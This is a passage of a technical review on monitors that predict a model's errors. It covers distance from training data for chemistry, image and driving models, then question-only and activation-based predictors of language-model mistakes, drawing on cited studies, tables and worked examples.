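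A later date therefore doesn't guarantee that a test structure is unfamiliar. A version of the benchmark on the website Polaris leaves out ligands that are very common in the training data and sorts the remaining 2,073 structures by similarity to that data. Only 76 of them have similarity scores below 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, while 477 score 80 or more. If a model's success rate dropped from 80% to zero on those 76 structures, its overall success rate would fall by only about three percentage points.

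*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results on 90 ligands for the least similar structures. AlphaFold3 succeeded on 26 of them, ESMFold2 on 25, Protenix on 19 and OpenDDE on 14. A monitor that rejected all 90 would have been right 71% of the time for AlphaFold3 and 84% of the time for OpenDDE. Distance is a useful warning here, but it is the same for both models, even though AlphaFold3 succeeded almost twice as often as OpenDDE.

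The benchmark's similarity score also depends on where the ligand actually sits in the protein, which a monitor would not know because it is what the model is supposed to predict. Until someone determines that position, a monitor can compare only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure with the training data. Ligands with similar chemical structures can sit differently in a protein, so this comparison may predict the model's error less well than the benchmark results suggest.

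Distance from the training data can also raise false alarms. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three models on many ligands of a single enzyme, Mac1, and found that they could accurately position ligands unlike those in their training data. The models placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 ångströms (0.25 nanometres) of its true position in 92% to 94% of cases, compared with 83% for a conventional docking program. This is an easier test than positioning the whole ligand correctly, and some predictions that passed it were still off by about 4 ångströms, twice the usual limit. But a monitor that only compared the ligands with those in the training data would have flagged many correct predictions.

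## Does distance predict error for images and machines that act?

Variational AI, a drug-discovery company, contrasts molecules with photographs in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. It tested several QSAR algorithms on predicting how strongly molecules block 37 kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target. For every algorithm, from averaging the nearest neighbours to a neural network, the error rose with Tanimoto distance to the nearest training molecule. For a random forest, the error rose in much the same way with four other measures of distance, including the variance of a Gaussian process. The company then tested ResNeXt, a neural network that assigns 80.9% of ImageNet photographs to the correct one of 1,000 categories. The probability that ResNeXt gave to the correct category was unrelated to the photograph's pixel-by-pixel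 distance from the nearest training photograph.

Variational AI has a commercial interest in this contrast. It has built its own neural network for predicting potency, and it argues in the article that better algorithms could predict accurately far outside today's applicability domains. The comparison is also uneven, because chemists designed fingerprints to record fragments, which often affect how a molecule behaves, while pixels record only the colour at each point. The closest pairs the company found among photographs of Persian cats and electric fans had similar patterns of light and dark, whatever they showed. Distances between photographs had the same distribution whether the two came from the same category or different ones. A short pixel distance is therefore almost no evidence that two photographs have the same correct answer.

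Random noise also increases pixel distance only slightly. According to *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020), test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, are on average 9.21 away from the nearest training image. Adding the heaviest of five levels of random noise raises this only to 10.58. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions random noise is almost at right angles to the line between two images. By Pythagoras's theorem, noise of length 5.2 gives a distance of √(9.21² + 5.2²) = 10.58. Noise more than half as long as the original distance therefore increases that distance by only 15%.

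### Similarity in a separate network's features

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used the embedding from one CLIP network, instead of pixels, to measure how similar each test image was to its nearest training image, and compared this with the accuracy of another CLIP network. CLIP networks learn from captioned images and classify a picture by matching it to the name of a category. On sketches of ImageNet's categories, accuracy was 35% where the similarity was 0.38 and 69% where it was close to 1, meaning the training data contained near-duplicates. Accuracy also rose with similarity on ordinary photographs. Variational AI's result therefore reflects the choice of pixels more than a difference between images and molecules.

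These accuracies are averages over groups of images, and errors on individual images are harder to predict. Suppose a model had 35% accuracy on half the sketches and 69% on the other half. A monitor that flagged the less accurate half would catch 68% of the errors but also reject 34% of the correct answers, for an AUROC of 0.67. Most real sketches fall between these extremes, so a monitor using similarity would probably do worse.

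Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested whether similarity explains CLIP's accuracy. They took a training set of about 200 million images, including ImageNet's training photographs, and removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training photograph was, about 4% of the total. Each sketch was then exactly as far from the training data as from ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50% to 45%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Distance to the nearest training image cannot explain the gap between 45% and 14%, and the researchers suggest that the size and variety of the training data matter too.

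### What a perfect detector of foreign images would miss

Guérin and colleagues, who simulated a perfect detector of foreign images, use the term "out-of-model-scope detection" for detecting a network's errors, to distinguish it from detecting foreign images. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three image collections, two networks for each collection, and nine kinds of foreign image. Three kinds showed new objects, three were ordinary images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three were adversarial examples.

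Their accuracy figures for brightened photographs show how the two tasks differ. The table assumes equal numbers of original and brightened photographs. One network classified the originals with 93.7% accuracy. The detector flags every brightened photograph and no others, so its AUROC for recognising them is 1 in every row.

| Brightness | Network's accuracy on brightened photographs | Share of all errors caught | Share of flags that are right | AUROC for errors |
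|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 80.4% | 76% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Tripled | 55.2% | 88% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Quadrupled | 37.9% | 91% | 62% | 0.81 |

A developer who saw only the perfect score could believe the system was safe, even though the monitor would miss between 9% and 24% of the errors. The simulated detector needs no access to the network, so an external monitor that recognised foreign images perfectly would miss the same errors. A brightened photograph also has no natural point at which it becomes foreign, so the test's builder has to choose one, and that choice changes the result. Across the 54 scenarios, the perfect detector missed a larger share of errors with altered images and adversarial examples than with new objects.

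Tests on foreign images can also favour the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, all of which used the network's features or output scores, and found that the ranking for catching errors differed from the ranking for catching foreign images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching foreign images. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its flags that were right stayed at 68%. An outsider would need to know which training images the network gets wrong to do the same.

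### When nearly every image is foreign

Sometimes a classifier has to work on a kind of image that was not in its training data. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) studied this problem. In one example, they trained classifiers on photographs, paintings and sketches, then gave them cartoons of the same objects. They ranked the cartoons by their distance from the training images in the classifier's features, because rejecting every foreign image would have meant rejecting every cartoon. In their illustration, the classifier was right on all nine of the closest cartoons and on two of the nine most distant.

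They repeated this for 32 such tasks, with nine classifiers and nine scores. Each threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the median results for three of the scores on three collections. The gain is the accuracy on accepted foreign images minus the accuracy on all foreign images.

| Collection | Score | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Coverage of foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
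| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | Nearest-neighbour distance | 11 | 66% |
| | Highest class probability | 7 | 84% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 80% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in new places) | Nearest-neighbour distance | 32 | 37% |
| | Highest class probability | 4 | 85% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 62% |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | Nearest-neighbour distance | 4 | 85% |
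| | Highest class probability | 3 | 94% |
| | Mahalanobis distance | −1 | 92% |

The monitor achieved the 32-point gain on the wildlife photographs while rejecting almost two thirds of them. ViM, another score based on features, gained 28 points and accepted 41% of them. Müller and colleagues compared ViM with the classifier's raw score for its top category over a range of thresholds and found similar trade-offs between accuracy and coverage. Much of the apparent advantage of distance therefore comes from a stricter threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, accuracy among accepted wildlife photographs was still 8 points below its level on familiar images when the monitor used nearest-neighbour distance, and 38 points below when it used class probability.

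Distance in the classifier's features was more useful when some images showed objects that the classifier had no category for. When Müller and colleagues raised the share of such images from zero to 25%, the gain from feature-based scores grew more than the gain from confidence scores. Similarity had the same advantage in chemistry for molecules outside the training domain.

All nine scores require access to the classifier's features or outputs, and the simplest confidence measure, the highest class probability, is still hard to beat. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 benchmark in which it was the best score for detecting errors across many data sets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews later work and also concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely do better, though no single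 score was best on medical images from new sources. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports a small test on CIFAR-10 in which the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.92 for class probability and 0.82 for distance in the classifier's features. Combining both with a third score gave 0.88, which is lower than class probability alone.

Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* why such combinations disappoint. Most distances in a classifier's features measure how clearly an image belongs to one category, and the class probability already contains that information. They found one exception, a score for how unusual the rest of an image's features are for its predicted category. Combining this score with class probability did at least as well as class probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were largest on naturally unusual photographs, such as objects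 seen from odd angles.

An external monitor may have a record of past mistakes to use in place of class probabilities, which it lacks. *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2024) uses such a record to decide which of seven image classifiers should handle each photograph, so that classifiers needing less compute get the easy ones. For each new photograph, the system finds the most similar photograph in each of 40 labelled samples and averages each classifier's results on those matches. The smoothness argument, applied to a classifier's chance of being right, justifies this method if different categories are at least some minimum distance apart.

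On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, this method used 40% less computing than always running the largest classifier, and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. When random guesses replaced the record, accuracy fell by 3.3 points for the same reduction in computing. On a harder collection with 200 categories, accuracy fell by 2.8 points with the record and 7.0 with random guesses. The record therefore helped to predict where particular classifiers would fail. The method measured similarity using the smallest classifier's features, so for the other six classifiers the measure came from a separate network. But Ding and colleagues assume that new photographs come from the same source as the labelled ones, so their results don't show that the method would work on cartoons or new wildlife cameras.

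### Cameras on vehicles

A car's monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for a driver or a backup system to take over. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. The autoencoder is trained on the same camera images as the driving network, and SelfOracle has no other connection to that network. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SelfOracle uses the difference between the original and rebuilt images to measure novelty. When this difference exceeds a threshold set during normal driving, SelfOracle predicts a failure.

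*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with three monitors that have access to the driving network. ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image influenced the network. The other two measure uncertainty, one by running the network several times with random parts switched off and the other by measuring disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained copies. In more than 70 simulated drives with over 250 failures, the uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye, and predicted most failures several seconds in advance. The ensemble detected most failures without any false alarms.

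Some of the failures came from snow or darkness, and others from faults that researchers had deliberately put into the driving network. A camera monitor cannot detect such a fault directly, but it may detect the consequences, because a machine that acts changes its own future inputs. Once a faulty network steers the car towards the edge of the road, the camera records views that are rare in the training data. By then the mistake has already happened, and the monitor has less time to prevent a crash. An outsider with the training images and steering commands could also train several copies of the network, but they would not contain the target network's fault.

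Newer camera monitors replace the autoencoder with a large vision network trained separately. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use such a network's features to estimate the density of a driving system's training images, and flag new images that fall where the density is low. Their best version recognised images with unexpected objects on the road with an AUROC of 0.95, and images with artificial fog or rain with an AUROC of 1.00. It beat seven methods that used the driving system's own features or outputs, the best of which reached 0.80 on the unexpected objects.

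Keser and colleagues also tested whether the density could predict errors. They trained a network on images of mostly German streets to label each pixel by category, such as road, car or pedestrian, and then gave it images of Indian streets. They scored it by how well its regions overlapped with the correct ones, averaged over the categories, where 100% is perfect.

| Indian images kept | Average overlap |
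|---|---|
| All | 43.6% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% |

Familiarity was related to accuracy, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the overlap by less than 6 points. The monitor was far better at telling the countries apart. A threshold that accepted 95% of the German images rejected about 99% of the Indian ones. A car using that threshold would hardly ever drive itself in India, and the threshold would not help find the Indian streets that the network handles well.

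*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared several kinds of monitor on a network that draws a map of nearby lanes from a car's cameras. It counted an average error of more than half a metre in lane position as a failure. The best measure of novelty in the network's internal features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.73. A probe, a small classifier trained on those features with labelled failures, reached 0.78. A monitor trained on the same failures but given only the finished map reached 0.83.

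The results were similar for a network that plans the car's path. A probe reached 0.87, and a monitor that saw the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.92. Adding internal features did not clearly improve either external monitor. Advani and colleagues conclude that a successful probe does not prove that a monitor needs internal access. Unlike SelfOracle, however, these external monitors saw the network's answer and learned from labelled failures, so the comparison does not show how well a monitor could do with the camera images alone.

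### Stated operating conditions

Developers of automated vehicles specify the conditions a vehicle is built for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and light, which engineers call its operational design domain. For an aircraft that lands by camera, the domain might include a range of distances and angles to the runway. European Union rules adopted in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles require a vehicle to detect when it is no longer within its operational design domain and to respond.

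Such a check can use a map, a clock, a speedometer or a rain sensor and needs no access to the driving network. Like the descriptor ranges in chemistry, it can miss untested combinations, such as a rainy night when the developer tested the vehicle only on dry nights and rainy days. The list may also leave out a condition that matters, such as low sun on a wet road.

Sensors can still catch conditions that a camera monitor misses. Keser and colleagues' best monitor rejected nearly every image with artificial raindrops on the lens. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of clear-weather images, it also accepted about a third of the images taken in rain with no drops on the lens. A rain sensor measures rain directly, so it can detect rain even when the image looks ordinary.

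A record of mistakes can help developers find conditions missing from the list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that embeds test images with a separate network trained on pictures and text. From each image's embedding, it subtracts the average for that image's category, which leaves mostly information about the surroundings. The method then groups similar images, and a language model describes each group. If a classifier often fails in one group, such as objects in deep shadow, the developer can exclude that condition or collect more training data for it.

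A vehicle can also fail inside its stated conditions. Grewal and colleagues write that SOTIF, a safety standard for road vehicles, attributes failures both to unknown conditions outside the system and to uncertainty within it. The second kind includes faults from poor training data or a badly chosen network design. A car with such a fault would pass every check of its operating conditions on a dry road in daylight.

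## Predicting a language model's mistakes from the question alone

A monitor for a chemistry model can compare each new molecule with a few hundred or a few thousand training molecules. The same comparison is much harder for a language model, which developers first train to continue text from an enormous collection. For OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish the collection, it contains about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If a monitor cut that text into passages of 1,000 tokens and represented each passage with an embedding of 768 numbers, a common length, the embeddings would fill about 12 terabytes. Many companies do not publish their training text.

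Even if an external monitor had the training text, a question's distance from that text would be hard to interpret. A passage that contains the answer may be no closer to the question than a passage on the same topic that doesn't. Developers also train the model further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which changes how it responds to questions that the original text covers. The monitor therefore needs a substitute for distance. It can search a record of questions the model has already answered, or estimate how often the question's subject appears in text like the training data.

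### Searching a record of past answers

The simplest way to use a record is a nearest-neighbour correctness predictor, which works as follows:

1. An evaluator gives the target model many questions with known answers and marks each response right or wrong.
2. A separate network computes an embedding of each question.
3. When a new question arrives, the monitor embeds it with the same network and finds the k closest questions in the record.
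4. The share of those k questions that the model got right is the estimated probability that it will get the new one right. The monitor flags the question if this estimate is below a threshold.

Suppose k is 5 and someone asks who directed *Jaws*. The closest questions in an invented record might be these:

| Recorded question | Distance from the new question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed *Alien*? | 0.11 | Right |
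| Who directed *Vertigo*? | 0.12 | Right |
| Who directed a certain forgotten silent film? | 0.14 | Wrong |
| Who directed *Casablanca*? | 0.15 | Right |
| Who wrote the music for a certain obscure western? | 0.19 | Wrong |

The model got three of the five right, so the estimate is 0.6. A user who wanted at least 80% accuracy would see a flag, even though the model almost certainly knows who directed *Jaws*. The embedding in this example groups questions by what they ask for, not by how famous the film is.

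Five neighbours also give a noisy estimate. If the model's true success rate on such questions is 0.6, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/5) = 0.22. With 100 neighbours this falls to 0.05, but the extra neighbours are farther away and may be quite different questions. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared using 10 neighbours with using 100 to choose which language model should answer a question. On a scale that combines quality and cost, 10 neighbours scored 49.2 on average and 100 scored 52.7. Random choice scored 40.4, and choosing with the results known in advance scored 64.9.

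### The locality condition

The method depends on a condition that Li calls δ-locality. Write u(x, m) for how useful model m's answer to question x is, which for a monitor can simply be the probability that the answer is right. Performance is δ-local if, for any two questions x₁ and x₂,

d(x₁, x₂) < δ implies |u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

where d is the distance between the embeddings and ε(δ) is an allowance that shrinks to zero as δ does. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 for questions less than 0.2 apart. If the model has a 90% chance on a recorded question, it must then have at least an 80% chance on every question within that distance.

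This applies the smoothness argument to the model's chance of being right, as OCCAM does when choosing among image classifiers. The correct answer can change completely between similar questions, as it does between *Jaws* and *Alien*, as long as the model's chance of knowing it changes little. This is a much weaker assumption than requiring the answers themselves to be similar, but real questions can still violate it. In the spatial puzzles of Kelly and colleagues, most models failed the same one of four close variants, and a monitor that had seen results only on the other three would have been badly wrong about that one.

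Li tested locality on science exam questions and school mathematics problems. For each pair of questions, Li correlated all the models' scores on one question with their scores on the other, then grouped the pairs by distance. Agreement fell as distance grew, and the correlation between the two was −0.815 for the science questions and −0.875 for the mathematics problems.

This is good evidence for choosing among models, but weaker evidence for flagging errors. Suppose three models have success rates of 90%, 80% and 70% on one question and 50%, 40% and 30% on another. The correlation between the two questions is perfect, because the models rank in the same order with the same gaps. But each model's success rate is 40 points lower on the second question, and a monitor needs to detect that drop. Grouping the pairs also hides how much they vary at a given distance.

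Li also proves that the number of recorded questions needed grows in proportion to (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy. Li's estimates of n for one set of text benchmarks range from about 2 to 28, although each embedding has 768 numbers. Halving the distance to the nearest recorded question takes 4 times as many questions if n is 2, and about 270 million times as many if n is 28. A record dense enough for one subject may therefore be far too sparse for another.

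Li recommends caution when a question's k-th neighbour is unusually far away or when the neighbours' results disagree. The distance check is useful because a perfect score among distant neighbours is weak evidence about the new question. But a question far from the record may still be one that the model's training covered well. Disagreement adds no information when the monitor judges a single model and answers are marked only right or wrong, because the share of right answers already determines how much the neighbours disagree.

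### Choosing a model and flagging its errors

Much of the research on predicting correctness from the question concerns routers, which read a query and choose a language model to answer it. Companies use them to save money by sending easy questions to cheap models. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with 9 to 112 models to choose from. The models picked by the nearest-neighbour router were right 76.95% of the time on average across the benchmarks, compared with 77.01% for the best method. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that will answer correctly if there is one.

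On a benchmark with nine models, Lu and colleagues increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to about 302,000, used a larger network to compute the embeddings, and fine-tuned that network for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points, to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router that used the larger training set and network, but no fine-tuning, also reached 69.4%. Similarity search therefore seems to extract nearly as much information from the embeddings tested as more elaborate methods can.

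Routers fall short mainly because they tend to pick whichever models are strongest overall. This works on most questions but fails on hard ones. Lu and colleagues define a hard question as one that at most three models answer correctly, or at most 30% of the models in a large pool. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Many different models answered them correctly, but the routers kept picking the same few.

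A monitor has a different task, because it compares questions for one model, while a router compares models on one question. Suppose two models have these chances of being right:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 25% |

A router should pick model A for both questions, and it can do so without reading them. A monitor for model A should accept question 1 and flag question 2. Detecting that question 2 is hard for every model would make the monitor useful but would not improve the router's accuracy, so a poor router could still contain a good monitor.

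The oracle can also be an impossible standard. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so it scores 99%. No real router can do better than 90%, because which model gets a given question wrong is a matter of chance.

Lu and colleagues tested for luck by collecting ten answers from each of the nine models to every test question and taking the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between tries explains little of the gap. This test doesn't rule out lucky guesses that a model repeats on every try. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick option C every time, and C may happen to be correct. If nine models guess in different ways, one of them will often be right, and its guess will count toward the oracle's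 accuracy.

The plateau is still a problem for part of a monitor's job. Some of a model's errors are on questions that most models get wrong, and others are specific to that model. To catch the model-specific errors from the question alone, a monitor must predict how one model differs from the rest, and 21 methods did this poorly. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need more than the question, such as part of a model's answer. Whether a model's own activations would do better is a separate question.

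### Trained assessors

An assessor predicts whether a particular model will answer each question correctly, which is what a monitor has to do. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained assessors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions. They combined four kinds of text embedding with three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. On new questions from the same collection, most assessors had an AUROC close to 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7.

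The best model-assessor pairs could accept many questions when the user wanted 80% accuracy, but the most accurate model was already right 75% of the time without a monitor. At 90%, the share of questions accepted dropped sharply, and above 95% it was near zero for every pair. Results were lower still on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not trained on. People are not obviously better at predicting a model's mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people did only slightly better than guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would answer correctly.

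*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the embedding with ratings of what a question demands. A language model reads the question and rates it from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and how unusual the question is. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. The ratings don't depend on which model will answer. A random forest then learns from the target model's record which combinations of demands lead that model to fail, and uses them to predict its failures on new questions.

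The researchers did this for 15 models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared the ratings with two alternatives: a random forest that used the average embedding of the words in the question, and a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question. The table gives average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models. For the last two columns, the researchers left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the assessor's training.

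| Assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Average word embedding | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the three assessors were almost equally good, so a developer who tested only on those would have had little reason to prefer one. On new benchmarks the embedding was useless on average and worse than chance for some models. Its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.85 to 0.40, while the ratings still reached 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the ratings are less likely to pick up accidental features of the training questions. But for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

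These AUROCs are much higher than those in *PredictaBoard*, partly because the questions are more varied. Suppose a model gets 95% of one benchmark right and 50% of another of the same size. A monitor that recognises only which benchmark a question comes from has an AUROC of 0.78, although it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark. The monitor can have the same advantage on new benchmarks if the ratings show that one is harder than another. This is useful for a chatbot that receives every kind of question, but much less so for a hospital or law firm whose questions are all of one kind.

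The success rates predicted from the ratings were also close to the actual ones, with an average gap of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and about 4 on new benchmarks. This accuracy matters to a user who wants to set a threshold by the error rate it will produce. But the collection had few questions hard enough to challenge the best of the 15 models, and o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on it, leaving the assessor less to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and extending the scales upwards. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

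### Counting how often the subject appears

A monitor can also estimate how much a model is likely to have read about the subject of a question. This would separate *Jaws* from the forgotten silent film, which the embedding in the invented example did not do. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested the idea with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The researchers turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions using templates for 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.

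They measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Counting mentions in the training text would have been more direct, but linking names to the right people and places across billions of tokens takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text. The logarithm of popularity had a correlation of about 0.4 with whether the answer was right for the strongest version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for a much smaller model. If the logarithm followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.4 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74.

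GPT-3 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. If a monitor flagged those 4,000, 81% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 65% if it flagged questions at random. It would catch only about 36% of the errors, and about 59% of the answers it accepted would still be wrong.

Popularity also predicted errors better for some relationships than for others. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity on questions about directors, but it was high at every level of popularity on questions about which country something is in, probably because the name often reveals the country. A monitor with a single popularity cut-off would therefore raise many false alarms on the country questions.

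The right popularity cut-off also depends on the model. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects, while accuracy on the 4,000 least popular questions rose only from 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters to 19% for GPT-3. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concludes that larger models can reliably remember less popular facts than smaller models can. Popularity ranks questions the same way for every model, so a monitor still needs some record of a model's mistakes to decide where to start flagging.

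The researchers used a subject's popularity to decide when to give GPT-3 outside information. If the popularity was below a cut-off, their system searched Wikipedia and added the best-matching paragraph to the question. For more popular subjects, GPT-3 answered from memory, because a misleading paragraph could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. This improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

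Newer tools make it practical to count mentions directly. The system of Min and colleagues uses an index that can count how often a phrase appears in OLMo-2's 4 trillion training tokens within milliseconds. A small language model picks out the names in the question. If they appear fewer than 1,000 times on average, the system looks up the question in Wikipedia before the model answers. Cut-offs between 1,000 and 10 million gave similar results.

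The average number of times a question's names appear in the training text can be high even when one of the names is obscure. If a question mentions one person who appears 5 million times and another who appears 3 times, the average is about 2.5 million, and the system will not look anything up before the model starts to answer. The system also checks each sentence of the answer for pairs of names that never occur near each other in the training text. A monitor that sees only the question could not run that check.

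Min and colleagues tested the system on questions that require combining several facts. On one benchmark, the smallest OLMo-2 model answered 20.1% correctly from memory, 23.7% when it looked up every question once before answering, and 32.7% with the full system. The second check probably accounts for much of the gain, since looking up every question in advance added only 3.6 percentage points. These figures include the benefit of the retrieved text, so they do not measure how well the counts predict errors.

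The counts were useful even for models with unpublished training data. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2's text in place of the training data of other companies' models, reasoning that large collections of web text overlap a great deal. On the same benchmark, the system raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5-chat by 8.7 points. This only partly solves the problem of unpublished data, because OLMo-2's text can't be used to identify what a company added from private sources or taught the model in later training.

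Counts also work only for questions that depend on remembering facts about something with a name. A model may fail a logic puzzle or an arithmetic problem that uses only common words, and counting those words would not predict the failure.

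## What the model encodes that an outside observer misses

A monitor that reads only the question gives the same verdict whichever model is about to answer. Suppose someone uses its yes-or-no flag for two models, A and B, and A gets a question right that B gets wrong. A flag is then a mistake about A, and no flag is a mistake about B. The monitor makes exactly one mistake on every question where one model is right and the other wrong. If D is the share of such questions, then

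monitor's error rate for A + monitor's error rate for B ≥ D

and the average of the two rates is at least D/2. For models that disagree in this way on 20% of questions, the average is at least 10%. Flagging at random doesn't help. If the monitor flags a disputed question with probability p, it is wrong about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, and these still add up to 1.

Suppose each model gets 80% of the questions right, in this pattern:

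| Share of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Right | Right |
| 10% | Right | Wrong |
| 10% | Wrong | Right |
| 10% | Wrong | Wrong |

A monitor that flagged only the questions both models fail would catch half of each model's errors and raise no false alarms. If it flagged every question that either model fails, it would catch all the errors, but for each model a third of the flags would be false alarms. The monitor's average error rate would be 10% in both cases.

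Fitting the monitor to one model's record of graded answers avoids this limit, because monitors fitted to model A's and model B's records can give different verdicts on the same question.

An outside monitor can learn a model's weaknesses from its marked answers if the errors follow a pattern, such as frequent mistakes in organic chemistry. But if one model happens to have memorised one painter's birth year and a second model another's, the wording of the questions doesn't show which model knows which year. A model's activations might show it, because they may differ depending on whether the model has recalled a date. This would be privileged knowledge, which is information that a model encodes about its own correctness and that an outside observer cannot recover.

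### Can one model predict another's errors?

If models have privileged knowledge, each should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two language models of similar size. They fine-tuned each to predict, from an exam question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The table gives the AUROCs on new questions from the same collection.

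| Predictor | Predicting Qwen's results | Predicting Llama's results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was better at predicting whether each model would answer correctly, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They emphasise the predictors' accuracy, which is weak evidence here because always predicting that Llama would be right would have done as well. Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, and the two predictors were 78.2% and 77.6% accurate in predicting its correctness.

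The AUROCs are consistent with a small effect of privileged knowledge. On average, the models' AUROCs were 0.01 higher when they predicted their own results than when they predicted each other's. Two similar comparisons between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters found advantages of 0.005 and 0.009. All three differences could be chance, because Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for predicting its own results also differed between those two comparisons, at 0.719 in one and 0.730 in the other.

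The same study suggests that a monitor gains little by knowing which model it is judging. Even when given only the question, a monitor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than monitors trained on one record each, so other models' mistakes helped predict the target's. In a version that was also given the option the target had chosen, removing the target's name from the training data lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. This version needed the name less because a monitor that can identify the correct option can tell that an answer is wrong regardless of which model chose it.

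### Why shared difficulty hides the difference

Tests like this can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. For the invented models A and B, a score could put the questions both fail at the top, the disputed ones in the middle, and the ones both get right at the bottom. This score contains no information about which model is right on a disputed question, but its AUROC for A's errors is still 0.97. Only one in 16 comparisons between an error and a correct answer involves two disputed questions. The score ties on those and ranks the rest correctly, so a monitor with perfect knowledge of A could improve on it by only 0.03.

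Real monitors score far below 0.97, but the same effect can make a probe look better informed than it is. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied probes that predict from the start of a model's reasoning whether it will solve a mathematics problem. When a model attempts each problem several times, the AUROC splits into two parts:

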